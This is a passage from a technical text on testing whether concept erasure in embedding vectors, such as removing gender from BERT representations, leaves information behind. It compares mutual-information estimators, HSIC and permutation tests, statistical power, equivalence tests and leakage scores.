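The figure can be lower only if the tester treats the vectors as samples from two smooth distributions, one for men and one for women, that may overlap. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that the value of mutual information depends on whether a variable is treated as discrete or continuous, and that you can't tell from a finite sample which is right. The rest of this section assumes smooth distributions, as most estimators do.

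### Why counting fails

The obvious estimate replaces each probability in the definition with its sample frequency. In a sample of 7,200 distinct vectors, each vector occurs once, with one label, so the estimated conditional entropy of the labels is zero. The estimated mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the labels, even if the vectors are pure noise.

Grouping similar vectors only helps in very few dimensions. Suppose that gender is balanced and independent of the vectors, and that the tester cuts each of ten independent coordinates in half, which gives 1,024 cells with about seven vectors each. By chance, most cells contain more vectors of one gender than the other, so the estimate is about 0.115 bits although the true value is zero. With twenty coordinates and over a million cells, nearly every vector is alone in its cell, and the estimate is above 0.99 bits.

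### Lower bounds from trained networks

The classifier bound, H(Z) minus the probe's cross-entropy, avoids counting vectors. H(Z), the entropy of the concept, is easy to estimate for a label with few values. With 7,200 training labels, estimating it from the label frequencies in the sample gives an error of about 0.0001 bits. For a continuous variable, the tester would have to estimate both entropies with trained models. McAllester and Stratos (2018) propose such a difference of two estimated entropies in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* and say that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

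Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which needs neither entropy. It trains a network T, called a critic, that takes a vector and a label and returns a number. By a result of Donsker and Varadhan, every critic gives a lower bound:

I(X′; Z) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

The first average is over real pairs of vector and label, and the second is over pairs whose labels have been shuffled to make them independent of the vectors. Each training step draws a batch of each kind of pair, computes the right-hand side, and adjusts the critic to increase it. The estimate is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

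MINE's lower bound on mutual information holds for exact averages, but the tester only has a sample. The logarithm of a sample average is biased downward, and subtracting it biases the estimate upward. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that MINE is then not a strict lower bound.

Memorisation makes the estimate much worse. Suppose the critic has memorised its training pairs and returns a large number M for each person's real label and −M for the other one. With balanced classes, half of the shuffled labels happen to be right, so the estimate is M − (M − ln 2) = ln 2 nats, or one bit, whatever the vectors contain. If only 45% of the shuffled labels in a batch are right, the estimate rises to 1.15 bits, which is more than the entropy of the label.

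McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in Belghazi and colleagues' proof of a theorem on how many examples MINE requires. The proof uses the range of T where it should use the range of e^T, so the number of examples required grows exponentially with the largest value T can take. Rare pairs with a huge e^T can dominate the average of e^T without appearing in the sample. Song and Ermon show that even with the best possible critic, the variance of that average is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats.

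These results matter little for gender. A balanced binary label allows at most one bit of mutual information, and at one bit e^I − 1 is 1, compared with about 22,000 at ten nats. The best critic is the logarithm of p(z | x′)/p(z), and this ratio cannot exceed 1/0.463, or 2.16, when 46.3% of the people are women.

For a concept with few values, there is a simpler reason not to use MINE. Any critic can be turned into a probe by setting q(z | x′) = p(z)e^T / S(x′), where S(x′) is the sum of p(z)e^T over all concept values. The classifier bound for this probe is

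E_real[T] − E[ln S(X′)],

while MINE's bound is E_real[T] − ln E[S(X′)]. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the classifier bound is at least as high as MINE's, using the same network. It also needs no shuffling. MINE is more useful for a concept such as exact age, where summing over all values is impractical.

InfoNCE also uses a critic, here a positive function f. It takes a batch of n pairs and compares each person's real label with all the labels in the batch:

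I(X′; Z) ≥ E[ (1/n) Σ_i ln ( f(x′_i, z_i) / ((1/n) Σ_j f(x′_i, z_j)) ) ].

InfoNCE remains a lower bound on average for any critic, provided the batches are new. Its best-known weakness is its ceiling of ln n, where n is the batch size. With batches of 128, Abdelaleem and colleagues saw it level off near 7 bits. This ceiling doesn't affect estimates for gender, which carries less than one bit. Labels in a large batch occur at nearly their true frequencies, so InfoNCE comes close to the classifier bound. With a perfect critic, balanced classes and batches of 128, it falls short by about 0.006 bits.

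### Nearest neighbours

Ross published an estimator in 2014 for one discrete and one continuous variable, which requires no training. For each vector, the tester finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and counts how many vectors of any label lie within that distance. Call this count m. If N is the total number of vectors and N_z the number with that label, the estimate in nats is

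ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(N_z) + ψ(m)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If men and women are completely separate, m equals k and the estimate is about the entropy of the labels. If they are thoroughly mixed, m is about k·N/N_z, and the terms cancel to about zero.

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it can be badly wrong in high dimensions. In the earlier example of narrow and wide classes with 768 coordinates, the mutual information is about one bit, but the narrow vectors all lie closer to any given wide vector than the other wide vectors do. With 3,600 vectors in each class and k = 3, m is therefore 3 for a narrow vector and about 3,603 for a wide one, which gives an estimate of −4.2 bits. The scikit-learn version replaces negative estimates with zero, so its result would indicate no leakage.

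Abdelaleem and colleagues say that many traditional estimators, including those based on nearest neighbours, often break down beyond about ten dimensions. A tester can reduce the vectors' dimension first. This can never raise the true mutual information, but it may discard the directions that carry the concept.

### An upper bound that a weak probe sets to zero

A lower bound can reveal leakage but not rule it out, so an upper bound would be far more useful for erasure. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose one that uses the true posterior:

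I_CLUB = E_real[log p(z | x′)] − E_shuffled[log p(z | x′)].

They prove that this quantity is at least the mutual information, and equals it only when the vector and label are independent. The table gives both quantities in bits for balanced classes, assuming the posterior probability of the more likely gender is the same for everyone.

| Probability of the more likely gender | Mutual information | CLUB |
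|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 3.248 |

For weak leakage, the bound is about twice the true value, which would be good enough. For strong leakage, the label's entropy of one bit is a tighter upper bound.

Nobody knows the true posterior, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained network and acknowledge that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If a probe ignores its input, both averages are equal and the estimate is zero. This happens with logistic regression on the earlier vectors (a, b), although the mutual information there is 0.996 bits. Cheng and colleagues prove that with a good enough network, CLUB either stays an upper bound or differs from the mutual information by less than the network's error. That error is the divergence D(q) between the true posterior and the probe's predictions, which the tester cannot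 measure.

CLUB can still help to detect leakage. If the vector and label are independent, its expected value on new data is zero for any probe, even a badly calibrated one. For example, if a probe always gives 90% probability to its preferred answer but is right only 60% of the time, the classifier bound is −0.42 bits, which is uninformative. CLUB gives 0.32 bits, which overestimates the remaining information but correctly indicates that there is some.

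| Estimator | With exact averages | With a trained network and new test data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier bound | Lower bound | Lower bound on average |
| MINE | Lower bound | Can be too high, because of the logarithm |
| InfoNCE | Lower bound, at most ln n | Lower bound on average |
| CLUB | Upper bound, given the true posterior | No guarantee in either direction |
| Nearest neighbours (Ross) | Neither | No network to train |

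### Certifying a small value

The best-known limit on estimating mutual information concerns large values. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method computes a lower bound from N examples and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with probability at least 96% it returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. Their proof takes a variable with an enormous number of values and replaces the rare ones with a small multiple of N² equally likely values. A sample of size N seldom repeats a rare value from either version, so samples from the two look the same. But the replacement has an entropy of only about 2 ln N, so the method can rarely return much more than that for either version.

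With 7,200 examples the limit is 22.8 nats, or 32.8 bits. Even a concept with 1,000 equally common values has an entropy of only 10 bits, so this limit doesn't prevent certifying that a concept is still present.

The same argument about repeated values shows that no method can certify that the mutual information is small without further assumptions. Suppose a population has M possible vectors, with M far larger than N², and a single coin toss permanently fixes each vector's label. The vector then determines the label, so the mutual information is about one bit. But a sample of N examples almost never contains the same vector twice, so its labels look exactly like independent coin tosses. An upper bound that is valid for every distribution must therefore be about one bit for such a sample, even when the labels really are independent of the vectors.

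Anyone who reports an upper bound near zero on the mutual information between representation and concept has made an assumption. They can assume that similar vectors have similar posteriors over the concept, limit the adversary to a family of predictors, or restrict the encoder itself. Jovanović and colleagues restrict the encoder to a decision tree that produces only k distinct representations, each many times.

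### Consistency tests and benchmarks

Song and Ermon suggest checking an estimator against three properties that mutual information must have. Each has a simple version for erased vectors.

- **Independence.** If the labels are independent of the vectors, the estimate should be zero. The tester can shuffle the labels.
- **Data processing.** Computing something from the vector should never raise the estimate, and appending the result to the original vector should leave it unchanged.
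- **Additivity.** Joining the vectors of two unrelated people, and predicting both their genders at once, should double the estimate.

Song and Ermon ran these tests on images, estimating how much information the top rows of an image carry about the whole. They compared estimators that learn to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, such as MINE and InfoNCE, with one that fits models of the distributions directly. The distribution-fitting estimator was nearly perfect on the additivity test but failed the independence test, giving positive values where the truth was zero. MINE and InfoNCE passed the independence test but failed additivity when the mutual information was large, with ratios that approached 1 instead of 2. Failing the independence test is more serious for erasure, where the true value should be small.

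Newer estimators have not solved this. *MIST* (2025) presents a network trained with supervision to estimate mutual information. The network roughly passes the independence test but is inconsistent on the other two.

An estimator that always returns zero would pass all three tests, and the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues includes one that comes very close to doing so. They paired CIFAR-10 images, small photographs in ten classes, so that the two images in a pair shared a known amount of information about their class. They then used a trained network to reduce each image to 16 numbers. The table gives the error in nats at three true values of the mutual information.

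| Estimator | Truth 0 | Truth 0.5 | Truth 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG (nearest neighbours) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL (nearest neighbours) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion model) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J (diffusion model) | 4.06 | 4.10 | 6.50 |

WKL's error equals the true mutual information in every case, as it would if the estimator always returned zero, so a test on independent data alone would show no error. MINDE-J, by contrast, is off by four nats when the true value is zero. Even MINDE-C's error at zero, 0.07 nats or 0.10 bits, is larger than the 0.07 bits that a linear probe could still extract in the earlier calculation for LEACE.

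The good results for MINE and InfoNCE probably don't carry over to erased vectors, because the network that produced the 16 numbers had made the classes easy to recognise, while an eraser is meant to make them hard to recognise. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE's error was still zero when the true mutual information was zero, but it was 0.24 nats when the true value was 0.5. A variant with a different bound was off by 0.41 nats in the second case, so it may have captured less than a fifth of the information. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best everywhere, and that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators.

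Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that neural estimators can be reliable if the dependence involves only a few underlying variables, no matter how many coordinates each vector has. In one of their synthetic tests, 256 examples were enough for vectors with 500 coordinates. Their procedure stops training early, repeats the estimate on smaller subsamples, extrapolates to unlimited data and reports a confidence interval. It also flags estimates that drift too much to be trusted.

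The subsampling check is worth copying in any erasure test, but the information an eraser leaves behind may not have a simple structure. An SVM could predict gender from vectors on which Akbari and colleagues' MLPs stayed at chance. The subsampling check can miss this kind of failure, because an estimate that is wrongly zero at every sample size looks stable.

### Mutual information or usable information

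Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best available probe because they see probing as estimating mutual information. Their experiments show that even then the resulting lower bound can be loose. They compared how much information BERT and fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, contain about parts of speech in eleven languages. Under their assumption that BERT's vectors are all distinct, the word itself is recoverable from its BERT vector, so BERT cannot contain less information than fastText. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. Sampling error aside, the Turkish BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits, although it was the best of 50 networks, and in an erasure test an error of that size could hide all the concept information that remains.

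Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their theory, a perfect probe would find the same information in BERT as in the sentence, and so would reveal nothing about BERT. They suggest that future work should study how easy the information is to extract.

Xu and colleagues define usable information as the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. This definition makes the family explicit, whereas estimators of mutual information rely on assumptions that are harder to see. Usable information also has a finite-sample guarantee, although that guarantee was too loose to certify an erasure.

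Xu and colleagues have the better case on measurement. A trained probe measures only the information that its kind of probe can use, so calling the result mutual information overstates what was measured. But Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to look for leakage, because a company that publishes edited vectors cannot control which predictors people will try on them years later. It makes sense to keep zero mutual information as the ideal, search with the strongest probes available, and report the result as a lower bound, along with the probe families that produced it.

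### HSIC as an amount

Several erasers minimise HSIC instead of mutual information because HSIC is easy to compute from a sample. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is zero, but Simai and colleagues prove that no function converts one into the other. For example, multiplying every vector by a small nonzero number leaves the mutual information unchanged because the operation is invertible, but with a fixed Gaussian kernel it can bring HSIC arbitrarily close to zero.

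In an invented example, the vector is a single number and the classes are balanced. The kernel for the vectors is exp(−(x − x′)²), where x and x′ are the values for two people, and the kernel for the labels is 1 if the two people's labels match and 0 otherwise.

| Vector | Mutual information | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for men, −1 for women | 1 bit | 0.2454 |
| +0.1 for men, −0.1 for women | 1 bit | 0.0098 |
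| +1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, otherwise −1 | 0.029 bits | 0.0098 |

The last two rows have the same HSIC, though one vector reveals everyone's gender and the other hardly anything. An eraser could reduce its HSIC penalty by 96% just by shrinking the vectors. Setting the kernel's width from the typical distance between vectors, as Simai and colleagues do in a simulation, prevents this, but it doesn't help if the eraser shrinks only the direction that carries gender and leaves hundreds of others unchanged. HSIC is suitable for testing whether any dependence is left, but a small value does not mean that little information remains.

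### Calibrating on a known number of bits

The planted labels that check a panel of probes can also check an estimator, if the tester knows how many bits they carry. One of the test distributions of Foresti and colleagues works well for this. With two labels it is very simple:

1. Toss a fair coin for each edited vector to get a label L of 0 or 1.
2. Draw a number U evenly between 0 and a, where a is at least 1, and compute Y = L + U.
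3. Rescale Y to a normal size and write it into one random direction of the vector, replacing what was there.

If Y is below 1, the label must be 0, and if Y is above a, it must be 1. In between, both labels are equally likely. Y therefore determines each person's label with probability 1/a and gives no information about it otherwise, so the mutual information is exactly 1/a bits. Setting a to 2 gives half a bit, and setting it to 20 gives 0.05 bits. The rest of the vector is unrelated to the label, so it adds no information. Applying any invertible function to the vector can then disguise the pattern without changing the mutual information.

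Patterns that need a nonlinear probe are just as easy to calibrate. If we give a fraction e of the examples the wrong label, the earlier product-of-signs pattern carries 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 40% wrong labels, this is 0.029 bits.

The tester runs the estimator on randomly generated labels whose mutual information with the representation is known, using the same sample size and settings as for the real concept. The tester covers several known values, including zero, and repeats each with new random draws to measure how much the estimates vary. An estimator that returns 0.05 bits for unrelated labels will report false leakage. If it returns about the same estimate when the true value is 0.05 bits as when it is zero, an estimate of zero for gender cannot rule out a pattern that reveals the gender of one person in twenty with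 certainty.

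## Statistical tests and the sample size they need

On a finite sample, a probe almost never scores exactly at chance, even when the vectors contain nothing about the concept. Researchers usually use a significance test to decide whether the gap is more than luck. The null hypothesis is that the edited vectors are independent of gender. The tester calculates the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if that hypothesis is true, and rejects independence if the probability is at most 5%. This 5% threshold is the level of the test, its false-alarm rate when the vectors are independent. The power of the test is the probability of rejecting independence when a leak of a given size exists.

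Failing to reject independence is evidence for it only if the test had power. A test on ten biographies will almost never reject, even if the eraser left information behind. If a test at the 5% level has 25% power against some leak, a non-significant result occurs 95% of the time after perfect erasure and 75% of the time with the leak, so that result favours perfect erasure by a factor of only 1.27. With 80% power the factor is 4.75. A small sample makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis, which is a disadvantage in most research but helps an eraser pass the test.

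### The permutation test

A permutation test works with any measure of dependence, such as a probe's accuracy.

1. Compute the measure on the real pairs of vectors and labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the vectors and compute it again.
3. Repeat this, for example 500 times.
4. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/501.
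5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05, which here means that k is at most 24.

If the vectors and labels are independent, the real arrangement is one of 501 equally likely ones, so it ranks in the top 25 at most 5% of the time. *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth, 2020) points out that this guarantee holds at every sample size and needs only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labels would not change the distribution of the data. Data with several tweets by the same author violate exchangeability, so the tester has to keep each author's tweets together when shuffling the labels.

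A trained probe can be tested by shuffling the test labels, without retraining. This can reveal leakage that a comparison with the majority baseline misses. Suppose 53.7% of 2,400 biographies are labeled "male", and a probe answers "male" equally often. If it is right 53.0% of the time, it falls below the majority baseline of 53.7%. But if its answers were unrelated to gender, its expected accuracy would be only 0.537² + 0.463² = 50.3%, and fewer than one shuffle in 200 would reach 53.0%.

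The test fails if the eraser was fitted with the same labels on the same vectors. Suppose the measure is the distance between the two class means. On LEACE's own fitting sample, this distance is exactly zero for the real labels, while shuffled labels produce two random groups whose means always differ a little. Every shuffle therefore gives a larger distance than the real labels, and the p-value is 1 regardless of how much concept information LEACE leaves in new biographies. A probe trained on half of that sample and scored on the other half falls below chance, as in the earlier calculation that gave 37%. A one-sided test cannot reject on such a score. A two-sided test would reject, but only because fitting the eraser on both halves made them dependent.

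Refitting the eraser after every shuffle includes this bias in the comparison. But the exact guarantee then applies to the hypothesis that the original vectors were independent of gender, which is already known to be false. The clean solution is to freeze the eraser and run the test on people whose data were not used to fit it.

### The classifier two-sample test

Gender is independent of the edited vectors exactly when men's and women's vectors have the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, test whether two samples share a distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart:

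1. Label the vectors in one sample 0 and those in the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what coin tosses would give.

Training a fresh probe covers the first four steps. For the fifth, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. Accuracy is therefore approximately normal around 50%, with standard deviation 0.5/√n, where n is the number of test items. For a concept with many values, such as exact age, the classifier can instead learn to distinguish real pairs of vector and label from shuffled ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab caution that specialised independence tests may be more powerful for this.

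They also derive the test's approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 50% plus ε, a one-sided test at the 5% level has power

Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this to a balanced concept.

| True accuracy of the probe | Power with 300 items | Power with 2,400 items | Power with 10,000 items | Items for 80% power |
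|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 7% | 12% | 26% | 61,800 |
| 51% | 10% | 25% | 64% | 15,500 |
| 52% | 17% | 62% | 99% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 53% | over 99% | over 99% | 620 |

Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many items. The first two columns match the test sets that Avitan and colleagues used for images and for text. They count a setting as at chance if its accuracy is within half a point of 50%, but with 2,400 items the 95% confidence interval extends about two points either side of the measured accuracy. A measured accuracy of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of almost 52%.

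The band is also so narrow that a probe's score would often fall outside it even after perfect erasure. If the tester had picked the round in advance, a probe that guesses at random would land in the band only 38% of the time, so about 14 of the 37 settings would count as "at chance". Avitan and colleagues count 32. Choosing the round by its test score raises the count, and so do probes that always give the majority answer, because their score exactly equals the baseline.

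The formula takes the probe's accuracy as given, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible probe needs more training data, which leaves fewer items for the test. Accuracy is the wrong measure in the earlier example where "male" was the best guess for every biography, because an accuracy test there has no power at any sample size or split. A permutation test on the probe's cross-entropy would detect that leak.

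### The HSIC test

HSIC measures dependence without training a classifier. It needs one kernel, k, for how similar two people's vectors are and another, l, for how similar their labels are. If (x, z) and (x′, z′) are the vectors and labels of two people drawn at random,

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(z, z′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(z, z′)] − 2 E[ E_{x′}[k(x, x′)] · E_{z′}[l(z, z′)] ].

The first term is large when people with similar vectors also tend to have similar labels. The other two remove the part that would be there under independence. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, turned this into a test:

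1. For a sample of m people, fill an m × m matrix K with the similarities between their vectors, and a matrix L with those between their labels.
2. Form the centring matrix H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by H subtracts averages.
3. Compute the estimate, trace(KHLH)/m².
4. Find the value that this estimate would exceed only 5% of the time under independence, and reject if the estimate is larger.

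For gender the formula becomes very simple. If l is 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, and the classes are balanced, HSIC is one eighth of

(average similarity of two men) + (average similarity of two women) − 2 × (average similarity of a man and a woman).

If these averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59, HSIC is 0.04/8 = 0.005. Whether that is large depends on the sample size m, because even under independence the estimate is above zero on average, by an amount that shrinks as 1/m. The fourth step therefore needs a threshold, which can come from shuffling the labels or from approximating the null distribution with a Gamma distribution. The two methods performed identically in Gretton and colleagues' experiments, but 200 shuffles took about 100 times as long as the Gamma approximation.

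They tested pairs of vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated, with up to 2,048 samples and at most four dimensions. Detection became harder with every added dimension of noise, and edited language-model vectors have hundreds of dimensions. A fixed kernel is also more sensitive to some patterns of dependence than others. Akbari and colleagues explain that a kernel test must assume the dependence is smooth, because with sufficiently complicated functions, any finite sample would show an apparent relationship, even between independent variables.

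### A test that needed thousands of tweets

Simai and colleagues ran the HSIC permutation test on the codes that their autoencoder produces from BERT vectors. They used tweets held out from training, with 500 permutations and a significance level of 0.05, and repeated each test on 20 disjoint subsamples. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence between the code and the dialect.

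| Dataset and representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Either dataset, unerased BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the erased codes were independent of dialect, the test should reject independence in about one subsample in 20. Four or more rejections in 20 would happen by chance 1.6% of the time, and ten or more almost never, so the codes do depend on dialect. But a researcher with only 1,000 held-out tweets would have found no dependence in any of 40 attempts, and could have reported that the codes passed a test of independence.

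Simai and colleagues take the thousands of samples needed to detect the remaining dependence as a sign that it is weak. That is fair for this kernel, but their eraser learned by minimising the same kind of measure, so another test might need fewer tweets. On DIAL-Sentiment, the test also detects dependence that the probes barely showed, since they all scored within one point of the majority baseline.

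The largest set of subsamples contained 100,000 tweets, but each test used at most a twentieth of them. A single test on all 100,000 would have far more power, but K alone would have ten billion entries and take up about 40 gigabytes. Random features, which Simai and colleagues use to approximate HSIC during training, avoid the need to store K.

### Testing that leakage is small enough

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the eraser. The tester first fixes the largest acceptable leakage, called the margin, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true leakage is at least that large. Rejecting this hypothesis is positive evidence that the leakage is smaller. For a balanced concept the procedure is:

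1. Choose the margin before seeing any scores, for example one point, which means an accuracy of 51%.
2. Score the finished probe on n new test items.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors, or 1.645 × 0.5/√n, to the observed accuracy.
4. Accept the eraser for this probe if the sum is below 51%.

If the observed gap is exactly zero, passing with a one-point margin requires (1.645 × 0.5/0.01)² items, or about 6,800. With 2,400 items, the smallest margin at which a gap of zero passes is 1.7 points, and with 300 items it is 4.7 points.

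These figures are too optimistic for planning. When the true gap is zero, the observed gap is above zero half the time, so a test with 6,800 items would fail a perfect eraser about half the time. For a perfect eraser to pass with 80% probability, the test needs about 15,500 items. Detecting 51% with 80% power takes the same number, because it only swaps the null and alternative hypotheses.

The margin should depend on the intended use. If a gender probe is right 51% of the time on balanced data, it predicts "male" two percentage points more often for men than for women. A company that would tolerate a two-point difference in its acceptance rates could therefore set the margin at one percentage point of accuracy.

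The conclusion of an equivalence test applies only to the probe tested. Simai and colleagues measured 2.8 points of leakage on DIAL-Mention with an MLP. With enough tweets, that probe would correctly pass an equivalence test with a four-point margin, even though a nearest-neighbour classifier found 7.2 points.

### Patterns that a given sample cannot exclude

No test can exclude every form of dependence, because too many different patterns can have the same strength. For example, there could be 10,000 ways to divide the edited vectors into two equal halves, each unrelated to the others. In one unknown division, men would make up 52.5% of one half and 47.5% of the other. A tester who knew which division it was could detect the leak in 2,400 balanced examples with 79% power.

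Berrett and colleagues prove a limit for everyone else. For any valid test at level α, at least one of M such patterns has power no higher than about

α + √( α[(1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1] / M ),

where ρ is the strength of the dependence, here 0.05. With n = 2,400 and M = 10,000 this comes to 9.5%, against the 5% that a test would reach by rejecting at random. With a million patterns it is 5.4%. Continuous vectors allow infinitely many, so for any sample size some pattern of this strength is practically invisible to the test.

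Strong dependence can be just as hard to detect. *BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) draws points from an eight-by-eight grid of small X-shaped crosses. Each coordinate limits the other to a few values, so the dependence is as strong as possible by one standard measure, total variation distance. In simulations with 20,000 points, many tests, including kernel-based ones, had no power against it, although the crosses are visible in a scatterplot. Most tests in use work best on coarse, low-frequency patterns, but *Discussion of 'Multivariate Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'* (2022) calls this a methodological choice, since a test could target any frequencies of interest.

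More data helps against any one pattern. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, gives a version of the known result that some tests keep their false-alarm rate at every sample size and eventually stop making mistakes as independent examples accumulate. But nobody can say in advance how many examples a given case will need. If the examples depend on one another, there may be no test that eventually stops making mistakes, as *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (2026) proves for pairs of binary sequences whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Vectors from successive words of one text also depend on one another, so it is safer to take one vector per text.

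### Testing for leakage beyond a proxy

Conditional leakage is straightforward to test when the proxy is categorical, like the 28 professions, but harder when it is continuous. With professions, the tester shuffles gender labels only among people in the same profession, so each profession keeps its share of women and the permutation test stays valid.

A continuous proxy, such as an embedding of a job description, gives nearly every person a different value, so labels can't be exchanged between people with the same value. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that, without further assumptions, if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution with a density in the proxy, it also detects every conditionally dependent one at most 5% of the time. Without a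 proxy, a valid test can detect some patterns of dependence, though it misses others.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. Two variables each consist of the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable, C, plus its own separate noise. The two are independent once C is known, because everything they share is in C, but they look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant. For any real conditional dependence, there is a conditionally independent case that looks like it, and a test that seldom rejects independence in that case can't often reject it when the dependence is real.

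The researchers doubt that hidden decimals explain why these tests fail in practice. They attribute false alarms to errors in estimating how each variable depends on C, and the same errors can occur in an erasure test. Suppose gender depends on the square of a proxy, and the tester compares a linear probe on the proxy alone with one that also receives the edited vector. If the vector contains the square, the second probe does better, and the tester will wrongly report leakage beyond the proxy.

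Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which makes the necessary assumption easier to judge. The tester predicts a coordinate of the vector and gender separately from the proxy, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. It can still miss leakage because it averages the correlation over all values of the proxy. In the earlier example of a flag for an unusual gender, the correlations among nurses and among surgeons cancel.

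Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require. For any one conditionally independent distribution, their false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is enough for all such distributions. Sutherland settles an open question by showing that no test with this weaker guarantee can eventually detect every conditional dependence, but also constructs a test whose power eventually exceeds its level for each one.

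### Many layers and concepts

A tester who checks three concepts in each of 24 layers runs 72 tests. Even if the erasure is perfect everywhere, an average of 3.6 tests will reject at the 5% level, and if the tests are independent, there is a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0007. Detecting 51% accuracy with 80% power then takes about 41,000 items instead of 15,500. A permutation test needs at least 1,439 shuffles to reject at the corrected level, because with only 500 the smallest possible p-value is 0.002.

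Layers of one model usually give similar results for the same people, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. For a single concept, it is better to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest probe score from any layer. The tester then compares the highest real score with these recorded maxima. This accounts for the similarity between layers, provided the scores are on a common scale.

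Any such correction reduces false findings of leakage but makes real leakage easier to miss. A researcher who wants to claim that all 72 combinations are clean should run 72 equivalence tests, rather than correct the level and report that nothing was significant. Because all the equivalence tests have to pass, each can stay at the 5% level without correction, but the sample has to be larger. If the erasure is perfect and the tests are independent, an 80% chance of passing all 72 with a one-point margin requires about 48,000 items per test.

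## Choosing and reporting a leakage score

The same erased vectors can show leakage by one score and none by another. Accuracy is the usual choice, but it can fail completely when one concept value is much more common than the other.

In an invented sample of 10,000 people, 9,000 have the concept. The eraser leaves behind a single binary feature, which is on for half of them.

| Feature | People with the concept | People without it | Share with the concept |
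|---|---|---|---|
| On | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| Off | 4,100 | 900 | 82% |

"Has the concept" is the best guess in both rows, so the best possible accuracy equals the 90% majority baseline and the measured leakage is zero. But people whose feature is off are nine times as likely as the others to lack the concept, and an adversary looking for the 1,000 people without it would find 900 of them in that half.

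Other scores do detect this leak. The label's entropy is 0.469 bits. It falls to 0.141 bits when the feature is on and rises to 0.680 bits when the feature is off, for an average of 0.411 bits. The feature therefore carries 0.058 bits of information about the label, or 12% of the label's entropy.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the feature has a higher value for a randomly chosen person with the concept than for a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. The feature is on for 54.4% of people with the concept and 10% of people without it, so it is on only for the person with the concept in 49% of pairs and has the same value for both in 46.4%. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.232, or about 0.72.

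A probe that predicts the concept only when the feature is on is right for 54.4% of the people with the concept and 90% of those without it, so its balanced accuracy is 72.2%. Its ordinary accuracy is 58%, 32 points below the baseline. An ordinary probe makes the same prediction for everyone, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and it misses the leak. To detect the leak, the tester has to either give the two classes equal weight in training or have the probe predict the concept only when its probability exceeds the prevalence of 90%.

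### What each score can miss

| Score | What it measures | Value without leakage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above baseline | How often the best guess is right, minus the majority share | 0 points | Shifts in probability that never change the best guess |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of the accuracies within each concept value | 50% for two values, 1/K for K values | Leakage that a badly placed threshold hides, and how certain the answers are |
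| AUC | How often the probe ranks a person with the concept above one without it | 0.5 | Patterns in which high and low scores both point to the same class |
| Cross-entropy in bits | Label entropy minus the probe's loss | 0 bits | Leakage that an overconfident probe has found |
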